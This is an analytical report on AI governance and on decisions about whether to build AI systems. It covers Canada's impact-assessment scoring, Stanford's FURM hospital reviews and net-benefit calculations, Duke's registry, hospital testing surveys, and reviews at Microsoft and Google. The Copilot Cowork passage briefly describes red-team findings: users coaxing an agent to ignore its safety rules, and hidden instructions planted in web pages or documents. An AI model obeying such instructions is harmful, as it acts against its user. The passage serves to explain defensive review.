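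The argument from general-purpose technology has some merit, because a list of forbidden applications suits a company that builds applications better than one that supplies a model for others to adapt. However, a model supplier could still promise not to build weapons, or not to sell to those who do. Google has kept policies on prohibited uses, but these govern what people may do with its models and features. The national security argument seems to explain more directly why Google dropped its pledge on weapons.

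The old rule let reviewers reject a proposal for a weapon without discussing its merits. Reviewers now have to weigh its benefits against its harms, and the proposer can count national security as a benefit. The proposal may still be rejected, but its chances now depend on who reviews it.

At Google, executives with expertise in responsible AI make the launch decision after considering evaluation results, mitigations and risks. This description omits benefits, although the test depends on them. Product teams may supply them, or reviewers may take them for granted. Google's *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone* describes responsibility as both reducing risks and improving people's lives, which implies that declining to build something useful is also a failure. That is true within limits, but it also suits Google's commercial interests, since the company makes money by building products.

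### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they start using an automated decision system. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Each answer carries points, and the Secretariat, which oversees how departments are run, caps the points for each area of risk. The table shows these caps alongside invented scores for the city's model, as if a federal department were proposing it.

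| Area of risk | What the questions cover | Maximum | City's model (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automation, whom the service reaches, legal authority | 22 | 12 |
| System | What it can do, who built it, who is accountable | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 8 | 4 |
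| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether they are reversible | 52 | 28 |
| Data | Personal information, security, bias and accuracy | 55 | 30 |
| Total | | 169 | 90 |

The department then turns the total into a percentage of the maximum. A score of up to 25 per cent is Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 is Level II, 51 to 75 is Level III, and 76 or more is Level IV (very high impact). The city scored 90 points out of a possible 169, or 53 per cent, so its model starts at Level III.

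A department can reduce its risk score by 15 per cent if it earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, which means at least 62 of the 77 available. With fewer points, it gets no reduction. Ten of the points are for consulting people, and the other 67 are for measures such as checking data quality, keeping audit trails, protecting privacy and allowing appeals.

Suppose the city has 54 points for its safeguards and 4 for consultation. Its total of 58 is only 75 per cent of the maximum, so the model stays at Level III. If the department consults more widely, for instance by bringing in groups that represent applicants, and earns another 4 points, its total rises to 62, or just over 80 per cent. The deduction reduces the model's risk score from 90 to 76.5, which is 45 per cent of the maximum, and the model drops to Level II.

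The first 58 points had no effect on the level until those last 4 were added. This cut-off encourages a department to work on its mitigations until it reaches 62 points and then stop. But the deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and a system with a risk score of 90 per cent or more stays at Level IV regardless of its safeguards.

No score leads automatically to refusal. A higher level brings heavier duties, including more demanding peer review and more human involvement in decisions. Other duties apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers before development, monitoring results and giving people a way to challenge decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires the responsible official to publish the final assessment before the system goes into production. An official might still choose to abandon a project because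 the duties were too expensive or the published answers too embarrassing.

A department has to state its reasons for automating and the benefits it expects for clients, but those benefits don't reduce the score. A model that found every error in the city would get the same level as a useless one if both used the same data and could do the same harm. Questions about data account for about a third of the available points, slightly more than questions about the effects on people's lives.

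The instructions tell departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This makes sense for mitigation questions, because a department shouldn't get credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But a cautious reviewer would want the opposite for risk questions, because a team that hasn't checked how its model affects disabled applicants could get a lower risk score than a team that has checked and found a problem.

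Departments also score themselves, although they should be ready to produce documents that support their answers. If the city overstates its safeguards and so drops to Level II, it may get a less demanding peer review, even though peer review is the step most likely to catch the exaggeration.

Systems like the city's can receive the lowest risk rating. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps staff prioritise employment insurance files gives a risk score of 30 under an earlier version of the assessment tool. This put the model at Level I, which required no peer review or public notice. A light review may well be appropriate, as prioritising work is less intrusive than picking people for extra checks. But under the EU's rules, a listed system that profiles people counts as high-risk even if its effects are shown to be minor.

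The main advantage of Canada's method is that outsiders can look up the questions, read the published answers and dispute any they think are wrong. They can't do this with a verdict that benefits "substantially outweigh" risks.

### Deciding whether to build at all

None of these rules is well suited to stopping a bad idea early. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so a team can build a prototype of a system that the Act bans it from selling or using. Google's principles cover development, but the executive reviews it describes lead to a decision about launch. Canadian departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, but they have usually decided to go ahead with a system before design starts.

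*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to responsible AI toolkits in general. Most toolkits, it argues, are written for organisations that have already decided to develop a particular system, so they can prompt only improvements that leave the basic idea intact. Bias testing can't fix an idea that the data can't support or that addresses a problem staff don't have. Teams also become more reluctant to consider alternatives after months of work on a project.

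The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a fraud detection system for more than two years before discovering that it had wrongly flagged over 90 per cent of its cases. The system affected hundreds of thousands of people in that time.

The design of many toolkits helps explain why the question of whether to build a system rarely comes up. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits, 16 of them from technology companies, and found that they mostly treat ethics as technical work for individual practitioners, such as running a statistical test for bias. Many also call for consulting affected people but give little guidance on how to do it, or on what to do when managers disagree. A data scientist who uses one can report that a model treats two groups unequally, but the decision to cancel the product usually belongs to someone who doesn't use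 the toolkit.

The objection is weaker against the better impact assessments, such as those from Microsoft, the Council of Europe and the Dutch government, which have teams consider early why they want a system. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), written for organisations without large technical teams, recommends seeking public input while a project is still an idea, when there is a chance to "reimagine" it. Kawakami and colleagues acknowledge that some impact assessments take place early, but they object that these assessments are not designed to get people with different jobs to discuss the idea together, and that their makers have rarely designed them with the people who will use them.

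The Situate AI Guidebook lists 132 questions that a public agency ought to discuss before committing to an AI tool. Of these, 52 are about goals and intended use, 38 about social and legal matters, 18 about data and modelling, and 24 about how the agency would run the tool. The guidebook was developed between November 2022 and June 2023 with 32 people from four US public agencies and three community advocacy groups, including agency leaders, AI developers, frontline staff such as social workers, and advocates for families who deal with public services. Each participant suggested questions, then commented on those that earlier participants had suggested.

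Many of the questions are hard to answer by ticking a box. One is what evidence there is that the problem exists and that technology could solve it. For another, participants imagine that the tool works perfectly and consider what new problems this might create elsewhere. For the city, a perfect model would mean more applications to correct, more disputes and probably a backlog of appeals, which nobody has budgeted for.

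An agency would use the guidebook in a workshop. A facilitator chooses the topics and invites the relevant people. The participants work through a shorter list of recommended questions (19 for goals and intended use) and add others if they wish. The facilitator notes disagreements and gaps in knowledge, then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the main counter-arguments and the remaining tasks. The agency then publishes the report and invites comments.

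Kawakami and colleagues originally required participants to reach a consensus before moving on. They dropped this requirement after agency staff said it was impractical and unnecessary, because people in different roles have different values and a workshop won't change that. The guidebook therefore produces a recommendation with the objections attached, and has no equivalent of Google's margin or Canada's levels. The agency's leaders can presumably ignore both the recommendation and the objections.

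Even so, there is evidence that agencies need such a conversation. One AI developer recalled that leaders had asked for a model to find fraud where nobody yet suspected any, apparently because it seemed a "cool thing" to do. The developer realised that the model would generate more referrals than the agency could investigate. In another account, a team tried to talk its leaders out of a fraud model because it would wrongly flag too many people for an intrusive investigation. In both cases the technical staff saw the flaw but had no regular occasion to raise it before receiving the assignment.

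Frontline staff have even less opportunity, and a workshop may not be enough to fix this. A social worker in the study warned that colleagues tend to avoid confrontation and might find it daunting to speak up in front of managers. Suggestions included making attendance compulsory, so that busy or nervous staff would not stay away, and letting frontline workers meet separately first and bring their concerns in writing. The current version of the workshops does not include members of the public, although several participants wanted it to.

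Kawakami and colleagues published the guidebook before anyone had tested whether it leads to better decisions, and they say that further research is needed. The agencies were planning pilots. The success criteria include better communication between staff, earlier attention to the resources a project needs, and more weight for social and ethical concerns. An agency could meet all of these criteria and still approve every proposal it received.

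Another difficulty with asking the question first is that people know least about a system before it exists. Rejecting a system early wastes little work, but the decision may rest on guesses, and some of the rejected ideas would have worked. Participants in the study wanted to return to the same questions throughout a project because their understanding of a tool changes as they learn what the data can support.

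Sometimes, though, the evidence for an early decision already exists. The city has about 100 applications in which last year's random checks found errors. If the benefits department held a workshop and asked what evidence it had about the problem, a caseworker might suggest sorting those files by cause. Two people could do it in a few days, before the city had paid anyone to build a model, and would find that about 50 of the errors came from the confusing question about household income.

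## Hospitals that estimate benefit before deployment

Some hospitals try to estimate how much good an AI model would do before they let staff use it. Stanford Health Care, Stanford University's hospital system in California, requires a FURM ("fair, useful and reliable AI models") assessment for any AI system that someone wants to introduce. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024) describe the process and its first six cases in *Standing on FURM ground*. They assess models early partly for a practical reason, which is that integrating a single model into a hospital's routine costs an estimated $200,000 or more.

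An assessment has three stages. The hospital's data science team first works out whether an idea is worth pursuing, then how to install the system, and finally how to tell whether it works. The first stage can take place before anyone has trained a model, so the hospital can turn down an idea before paying to build the system. After each stage, the team writes a report with a recommendation, and a committee of leaders from the hospital and the medical school reviews it.

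### From a prediction to a treated patient

The team starts the first stage by describing which patients the model would cover, what staff would do with its output, and whether an alternative already exists. Callahan and colleagues include the full report for one case, a model that looks for undiagnosed peripheral artery disease. The disease narrows the arteries that supply the legs, and many people are diagnosed only at a late stage, when they may need an amputation. The model would score primary care patients aged 50 and over. A high score would prompt a doctor to order a test that compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm, and some patients would then see a specialist.

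The team draws all these steps in a diagram, because a correct prediction does nothing for a patient whom nobody has time to test. A measure called net benefit shows how much this can matter:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients the model scores, TP is the number of ill patients it correctly flags (true positives), and FP is the number of healthy patients it flags by mistake (false positives). The threshold p is the risk of illness at which a doctor would consider follow-up only just worthwhile. At that risk, the expected benefit (p times the benefit of catching one ill patient) equals the expected harm (1 − p times the harm of following up one healthy patient). So p/(1 − p) is the harm of a false alert divided by the benefit of a correct one. If p is 10 per cent, this ratio is one ninth, so the doctor would accept nine unnecessary follow-ups to find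 one ill patient.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, and sends 250 alerts, of which 80 are correct and 170 are false. If each false alert is weighted at 1/9 of a correct one, the net benefit is 80/1,000 − (170/1,000) × (1/9), or about 0.061, which is equivalent to finding 61 of the ill patients with no false alerts. Following up no one would have a net benefit of zero, and so would following up all 1,000 patients, because the 900 wasted follow-ups would cancel out the 100 useful ones.

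If the nurses have time for only 100 of the 250 alerts and pick them at random, they can expect to reach 32 ill patients and 68 healthy ones. The net benefit then falls by 60 per cent, to about 0.024, even though the model is as accurate as before.

Even if the hospital bought a better model and 95 of the 250 alerts were correct, the nurses would reach only 38 ill patients, for a net benefit of about 0.031. Hiring enough nurses to follow up 200 of the original model's alerts would achieve more, about 0.049. The cheapest solution might be for the nurses to start with the patients who have the highest scores. If the top 100 included 50 who were ill, the net benefit would be about 0.044 with the same model and nurses.

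The benefit therefore depends on the workflow (who acts on the alerts, how many they can handle and in what order) as well as the model. *Bridging the Gap* (Salwei, Morse and colleagues), guidance from the Coalition for Health AI, makes a similar point. In its example, a score that predicts when patients are about to get worse is likely to be more effective if the hospital has a rapid response team on duty around the clock.

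Stanford's team explores such limits with APLUS, a tool that sends simulated patients through the workflow and caps how many of them staff can see each day. For the artery disease model, the team gave each outcome a score that weights a patient's remaining years of life by their quality. A healthy patient who gets no treatment scores 1. Medication raises the score of a patient with moderate disease from 0.85 to 0.90, but lowers a healthy patient's to 0.95. Surgery raises the score of a patient with severe disease from 0.60 to 0.68, but lowers a healthy patient's to 0.70. On these figures, a needless operation does almost four times as much harm as a necessary one does good. The results therefore depend heavily on the team's further assumption that the specialist always chooses the right treatment.

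The team compared two workflows. In one, nurses review the scores and refer patients straight to a specialist. In the other, an alert appears on a doctor's screen during a visit, and the doctor may ignore it. When the specialist could see two patients a day, increasing the number nurses could screen beyond three a day added little benefit, because the extra referrals would have had to wait. In the doctors' workflow, the best model did better than flagging every patient only if doctors read more than about 40 per cent of their alerts. When doctors read fewer, the specialist wasn't overloaded, so it mattered less which patients the doctors referred.

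A manager could use these results to decide how many nurses to hire. But the results come from simulated patients, and Callahan and colleagues don't compare them with what happened to real patients.

### Finances, ethics and a planned trial

The first stage also includes a financial projection, which compares the hospital's costs and income with and without the model. In the projection for the artery disease model, a large share of the profit would come from ankle tests on patients whom the model had flagged by mistake, even though false alerts reduce its net benefit to patients. The team noted that insurers might object. Profit from false alerts is a good reason to keep the financial projection separate from the estimate of net benefit, as Stanford does, since a single total could make a less accurate model look like a better investment.

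For the ethical part, assessors interview people involved with the project about responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, avoiding harm and patients' autonomy. They look for what they call value collisions, where groups such as doctors and patients want different things from the model. They also test the claimed benefit by asking what evidence there is that patients would do better, and whether the proposers have realistic expectations of how doctors will respond to the output.

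The artery disease model raised several concerns. One of its aims was to find cases that doctors miss in women and non-white patients, but most of the patients it would cover were white, and there might be too few non-white patients to tell whether it helped or harmed them. It was unclear who would track how doctors used the predictions. Nobody had tested the model for safety or defined a suitable test. The ethics assessors had interviewed only the people leading the design. The team still recommended going ahead with planning.

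In the second stage, the team works out how to build and test the model, whether the hospital's computers can run it, and who will be responsible for it, including someone with a budget and a clinician to champion it. The simulations had favoured a deep learning model for artery disease, but the second-stage plan specifies a random forest, an older and simpler method.

In the third stage, the team plans how to evaluate and monitor the model. The model first runs on current patients with its output hidden from staff, so the team can check that it behaves as it did on old records. Staff then start to act on the output. For artery disease, the team planned a randomised trial that would offer screening to half of the patients on the high-risk list and use the other half as a comparison group.

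This trial's main outcome is diagnosis of the disease. That is convenient to measure, but a programme that tests more people will nearly always diagnose more cases. Heart attacks, strokes and amputations are better evidence of whether patients benefit, and the plan lists them as secondary or longer-term outcomes. Monitoring is slow because the hospital has to wait up to a year to learn whether a prediction was right. Meanwhile, the team would watch for changes in the patients, the scores and how often staff act on the scores. Once a year, it would consider retiring the model.

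A trial like this could show whether people are better off with the model, which is the hardest of the four possible effects of an assessment to establish. Even if they are, the trial couldn't show whether FURM was the reason.

### The first six cases

All six projects completed the first stage, and two of them advanced to implementation.

| Proposed use | Patients affected a year | Finances | Example of an ethical concern | Outcome |
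|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral artery disease | About 1,400 | Self-sustaining | Meant to help women and non-white patients, but would mostly cover white patients | Advanced |
| Estimating calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans | About 5,800 | Self-sustaining | Unclear who would be responsible for acting on the scores | Did not advance; no reason given |
| Preventing unplanned emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs outside support | May favour patients who are readier to seek care | Did not advance; full-time nurses too expensive for so few patients |
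| Screening for a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs outside support | Other patients may find it harder to get a heart tracing | Did not advance; too few patients for the cost |
| Improving records and billing codes for inpatients | About 35,000 | Self-sustaining | Patients may face higher bills | Advanced |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside support | No test in a clinical setting, and unclear what safety testing would mean | Did not advance; missed cases too costly compared with the gains from correct alerts |

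A project's finances predict its outcome better than anything else in the table. Callahan and colleagues write that a project doesn't have to pay for itself to be approved, but none of the three that needed outside support advanced. The number of patients affected is a weaker predictor. The sepsis model would have affected nearly twice as many people as the artery disease model, and the calcium model about four times as many.

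Ethical concerns don't seem to have decided any of the six cases. The clearest sign is that nobody knew what a safety test should consist of for either the sepsis model or the artery disease model, yet only one of them stopped. According to Callahan and colleagues, the hospital's leaders tend to consider a project worthy if it would benefit many patients, is financially sustainable, and raises only ethical concerns that the hospital can monitor or fix by changing the workflow. This suggests that an ethical objection usually leads the hospital to set conditions on a project rather than reject it.

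The project with the widest reach was a tool for records and billing codes. Better records can help doctors, but better billing codes mainly help the hospital, and the ethics assessors worried that patients would pay more. The tool would therefore affect the 35,000 patients in the table, but not necessarily help them. A hospital needs income to treat anyone, so it is reasonable to count that income as a benefit, but the project's approval is not evidence of a large benefit to patients.

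Some of the refusals seem provisional. When the data science team recommends against a project, it discusses with the proposers what changes might reverse its recommendation. The cancer project covered only breast cancer, lung cancer and lymphoma, and would have become more affordable if the same nurses had also served patients with other cancers. Discussing such changes is more useful than simply refusing, because it distinguishes bad ideas from projects that are just too small.

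These six cases are reasonable evidence that estimates of benefit and cost can inform decisions at one hospital, since the stated reasons for refusal follow from the projections. But they are weak evidence that FURM caused the decisions, because the people reporting the cases also run the process and have no comparison group of similar projects that weren't assessed. A finance director might well have rejected the heart attack tool, with 150 patients a year, after a quick cost estimate, since cost also ends many AI projects outside hospitals. Callahan and colleagues also don't report how patients fared under the two projects that advanced, or what patients lost, if anything, because the other four did not.

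The process was also slow. In 2024 the team could complete one assessment a month, and each of the three stages required a separate assessment. The team hoped to bring three to five projects a year to deployment, but taking four through all three stages would fill the year and leave no time to assess ideas that should be rejected.

The team did only part of the assessment for at least one proposed tool, which would use OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages. It assessed only the ethical issues so that the project could move to a pilot. The team judged estimates of usefulness and cost unnecessary, although these estimates set FURM apart from most other frameworks.

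### Patients join the ethics review

Since then, Stanford has built up the ethical side of the process. Stanford HEAL-AI Lab's *Our Process* describes an assessment that a small team can finish within 30 days. For each tool, the lab interviews eight to ten people, including those proposing it, the staff who would use it, and patients. These interviews are a clear improvement on the artery disease case, where the assessors heard only from the designers.

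The lab also recruited a standing panel of 14 patients and trained them in the basics of AI. According to Stanford Health Policy's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance*, the patients meet in monthly focus groups to discuss simple explanations of the tools and questions about what patients value. The panel and a group of AI ethics experts also review the lab's draft reports.

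The lab seeks patients' views on, among other things, how to weigh false alerts against missed cases. In the net benefit formula, p represents this trade-off. A patient who would accept 19 needless tests to avoid one missed diagnosis is in effect choosing a p of 5 per cent. Data scientists have no special expertise in this choice, and doctors may choose differently from patients because they don't have to undergo the tests.

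Patients have also influenced decisions about practical problems, including alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws, according to Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford's Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy who co-directs the lab, told the news site STAT that it is "really easy" for clinicians and managers to fall in love with technological solutions.

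Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, conclude that involving patients is feasible and valuable, and report that it hasn't delayed assessments. Two of the four authors are patients on the panel and the other two run the lab, so the judgement comes from people who believe in the project. The paper is good evidence that patients can take part, which some people doubted because the subject is so technical, but it isn't good evidence of how often their advice changes a decision.

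Part of the Stanford HEAL-AI Lab's role is to coach proposers to make "the strongest possible case" for their plans. This should improve the plans, but it also makes the lab a less detached critic. Stanford reduces this problem by leaving the decision to the executive committee. The lab writes that it sometimes helps the organisation say no, either because the risks seem to outweigh the benefits or because the benefits are too modest to justify the investment, but it doesn't report how often this happens.

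The sample reports in Stanford HEAL-AI Lab's *Resources* cover a tool that helps radiologists write reports, another that writes summary notes of clinic visits, and a third that predicts whether an appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay will succeed and drafts the letter. Net benefit is little help in assessing a tool that writes notes, because the tool sends no alerts to count as right or wrong. The hospital has to measure other things, such as how much time doctors save and how many mistakes they have to correct.

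### Duke and the missing count of refusals

Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina take a similar approach. In the university's *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, who directs AI governance there, says the team first asks whether a tool for drafting notes or sorting patients' messages reduces workload without introducing errors. If the answers are unclear, or the tool creates more risk than benefit, she says, "we do not move forward".

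Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, including simple formulas that doctors have agreed on among themselves. This avoids arguments over whether a product is AI, and it covers old scoring rules that can do as much harm as a new model. Duke Health keeps the registry and evaluates the tools at checkpoints from development or purchase through to monitoring. The checkpoints include a silent evaluation like Stanford's, according to the review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*.

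Duke's programme began adding models in January 2021 and was managing 52 by the following year, according to *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022). That is many more than Stanford's six cases, and it shows that a hospital can keep track of its algorithms. But the total doesn't indicate whether Duke has refused any models, and the public accounts of the programme don't include a number of refusals.

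*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, which predates the FURM paper, reports ten deployments, two retirements and one non-deployment across nine applications at another large health system. The paper uses "retirement" only for applications that the health system no longer needed, not for those withdrawn because of errors or poor performance, so the two retirements are not evidence that the review was strict. The health system reasonably counted the non-deployment as a success, but one case is weak evidence of how often to expect a committee to refuse a tool.

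Hospitals that want to copy these programmes may also find too little written guidance on how to do it. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, rated 19 governance frameworks for health care on a scale from 1 to 7. Seventeen of them, including two from Duke, scored 3 or less on implementability, which covers matters such as feasibility, resources and whether a framework would work elsewhere. The scores measure what the documents explain, so a hospital could run an excellent programme and still score low.

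### How many hospitals test their models

Stanford and Duke are wealthy teaching hospitals with their own data scientists, so they may not be typical. National surveys cover a wider range of hospitals, although they measure testing rather than benefit. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) summarises research published in *Health Affairs* and led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota. Of 2,425 US hospitals that answered a survey in 2023, about 65 per cent used predictive models. Among those users, 61 per cent evaluated their models for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias.

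The *Health Affairs* figure for bias testing seems to cover only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief that draws on the same survey, separates these hospitals from those that tested only some or a few. In 2023, 44 per cent tested all or most of their models for bias and another 29 per cent tested some or a few, so the share that never tested for bias was probably less than half.

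In 2024, 71 per cent of hospitals with predictive models tested all or most of them for accuracy, up from 63 per cent the year before, and 57 per cent tested all or most for bias. However, 21 per cent said they didn't know whether anyone had tested for bias. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology, so any results in these hospitals had probably not reached the people in charge. Only about half of the hospitals surveyed responded. The researchers adjusted for differences such as size and location, but they couldn't adjust for how conscientious a hospital is, and careful hospitals may be more willing to answer questions about their testing.

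A hospital may test every model and still not know whether any of them helps. The 2024 survey questions described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* covered accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch, all using the hospital's own data, but not estimating benefit beforehand. In the worked example, a hospital would have passed the same accuracy test whether its nurses could follow up all 250 alerts or only 100.

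The hospitals that most need to test a model are often the least able to do so. A rural hospital that buys a model off the shelf may treat patients very different from those in the vendor's data. Yet the *Health Affairs* study found that local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had high profit margins or belonged to a larger group, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Nong's team suggested that possible reasons for not testing include cost, a lack of technical staff and a belief that nobody requires it. A full FURM assessment would be even harder for these hospitals. The simulation software is free, but the financial projections need help from a finance department, and the ethical part needs people with time to conduct interviews.

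Hospitals are also adopting tools that these surveys of predictive models don't cover. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. A year earlier, 32 per cent used it and another 25 per cent planned to. Many hospitals that had no such plans must therefore have adopted it within months. The most common use, at 73 per cent of all hospitals, was writing up notes from conversations between doctors and patients.

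## What companies disclose about their own reviews

Stanford Health Care published the outcomes of its first six cases, including the four projects that went no further. The largest technology companies review far more AI systems and describe their procedures in long annual reports, but they disclose much less about what their reviewers decided. Most of what outsiders know about refusals comes from interviews that companies granted, leaked documents, or people who resigned.

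### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme

Microsoft puts its highest-stakes AI systems through an extra review called Sensitive Uses. According to Microsoft's 2026 transparency report, a system needs this review if its foreseeable use or misuse could have any of these effects:

- a consequential effect on someone's legal status or opportunities in life, for instance from a system that decides which patients get care first
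- significant physical or psychological injury, for instance from a system that issues safety alerts in a factory
- a restriction of people's human rights, for instance from cameras in public places that could interfere with the right to assemble

Including misuse is sensible because it stops a team from avoiding the review by pointing to its good intentions. Anyone could foresee that some caseworkers in the city's benefits department might refuse an application because of its score, even though the department doesn't intend this.

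Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs the reviews together with the engineers who build a product or adapt it for a customer. Reviewers help the engineers identify risks, the engineers test for those risks and add safeguards, and assessors check the results before release. In 2021 the review panel consisted of specialists in fields such as human rights, data science and engineering, according to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). In one difficult case, involving software that imitates voices, the panel consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who now co-leads the council of senior executives that oversees responsible AI.

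Microsoft's programme has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. It handled over 450 of these between July 2025 and June 2026, about double the earlier average of roughly 230 a year. More than 30 per cent of the recent cases involved AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, or similar autonomy in office software. Nearly 30 per cent were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for health care and life sciences. Over the same 12 months, Microsoft also carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features, about ten per working day.

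These large numbers are good evidence that staff at Microsoft use the process. But Microsoft breaks the Sensitive Uses cases down by technology, customer and industry, not by outcome. It writes that it "processed", "supported" or "reviewed" them, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel refused many of the recent cases or none. They also can't tell how many systems met one of the criteria but never reached the panel.

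Microsoft's case studies give a better idea of what a review does. Copilot Cowork is an agent that works inside an organisation's Microsoft 365 software, where it can send emails with attachments and manage calendars. It qualified for a Sensitive Uses review because it can act on its own. The panel and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses, together identified several risks. A user might talk the agent into ignoring its safety rules. An outsider might hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, to make it do something its user never wanted. The agent might also produce harmful content or make mistakes.

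The product team tested for these risks and added safeguards to Microsoft 365's existing ones. Cowork has to get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. It warns users about suspected hidden instructions and labels its output as AI-assisted. It refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics. Microsoft released it through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

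The refusal to evaluate employees is the most impressive of these changes, because it removes something many managers would have liked. The approval step may be weaker than it looks, since a user who begins by telling Cowork to deal with the whole inbox has arguably approved everything that follows. It is also unclear how much of this came from the review, because Microsoft doesn't describe the design the team first submitted. Some features, such as limiting Cowork to files its user can already open, could have been planned from the start. Microsoft reports that Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" in testing, but gives no figures and doesn't say what it was compared with.

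The link from risk to design change is clearer for Copilot Health, which answers health questions using a person's medical records and data from wearable devices. The review identified the risk that users would leave out important details. For example, a user who asks about a sore calf might not mention a recent long-haul flight, which would make a blood clot more likely. The team therefore designed the product to ask follow-up questions. To reduce the risk of answers from unreliable sources, the team also added cards written by Harvard Health on more than 500 common conditions and treatments. The first release, in May 2026, went only to selected adults in the US.

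Microsoft, unusually, acknowledges a safeguard's drawback in its account of an image generator, MAI-Image-1. Testers found that the model sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them, for instance in a picture of people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter, knowing that this would also block some harmless requests.

Microsoft released all three of these products, and its case studies are mostly about making them safer. More than 250 clinicians helped test Copilot Health for helpfulness as well as safety, but Microsoft doesn't compare it with an ordinary web search or a call to a nurse. It gives no estimate of Cowork's benefit. In its 2022 guide, Microsoft called for evidence that a system is better than the alternatives, so these omissions are disappointing.

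### Google's launch review

Google divides the work of reviewing its AI systems among several groups. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), a launch review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves the release of new models. Products built on those models go through central risk reviews by experts and through forums for particular kinds of application. A separate council of senior managers and members of the parent company's board makes recommendations on the long-term risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence.

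Google says that before a launch, it evaluates the risks and decides whether the safeguards are adequate or the product needs more. This description doesn't include the option of not launching the product. The forum that approves models can presumably withhold approval, but Google's account of launch review doesn't identify any product that reviewers rejected or include the number of rejections.

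Google describes safeguards it added to its products. The Chrome browser has an agent that can carry out tasks on websites, and a second AI model checks each action the agent proposes and blocks any that don't match what the user wanted. The agent can use only data related to the task, and a person has to confirm sensitive actions such as payments, social media posts and the use of saved passwords. Google also made it optional for users to connect their personal data to its Gemini assistant.

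Chrome's confirmation step closely resembles the one in Copilot Cowork. Google and Microsoft have different review processes, so perhaps any competent team building an agent would have added this step anyway. Or both companies' reviewers may have insisted on it. Google's report doesn't show which explanation is right, because Google, like Microsoft, describes the finished safeguards but not the original plan.

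Google gives more detail about its Gemini 3 model. It published a separate document explaining why it considered the model safe to release, gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access, and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. Outside testing makes it harder for a company to overlook an awkward result. But these tests mainly covered severe risks such as cyberattacks, and a model could pass all of them and still not be very useful.

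One of Google's internal teams also completed more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff tried to provoke its AI systems into harmful behaviour. Like Microsoft's count of 2,500 reviews, this figure measures effort. The number of exercises that led to a delay or a redesign would be more informative.

### Projects stopped or limited at Google, Microsoft and IBM

The best public account of refusals at large technology companies is still a Reuters report from 2021. Reuters interviewed the people in charge of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM, and described four decisions in some detail.

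| Proposal | Who decided | Decision | What had followed by September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: help a financial firm decide whom to lend to | A Google Cloud committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers | Refused unanimously in October 2020 | Google Cloud turned down all deals on creditworthiness until it could resolve its concerns |
| Google: new features that read people's emotions | A company-wide council of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers | Blocked | A Google Cloud committee was reviewing an older service that sorts photos of faces by expression |
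| Microsoft: imitate a voice from a short sample | The Sensitive Uses panel | Allowed with restrictions, after more than two years of debate | Full release in February 2021, with checks that the speaker consents and approval of purchases by a trained team |
| IBM: adapt facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings | A board of about 20 department leaders | Refused early in the COVID-19 pandemic | IBM announced the end of its facial recognition service six months later |

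The lending decision is good evidence that a review can stop something profitable. Google Cloud expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, and wanted a share of it. The committee refused because it concluded that a model trained on past lending would risk repeating past discrimination. But it treated the refusal as a postponement, telling the sales team that Google Cloud aimed to develop credit products someday, once research on unfair bias had advanced enough.

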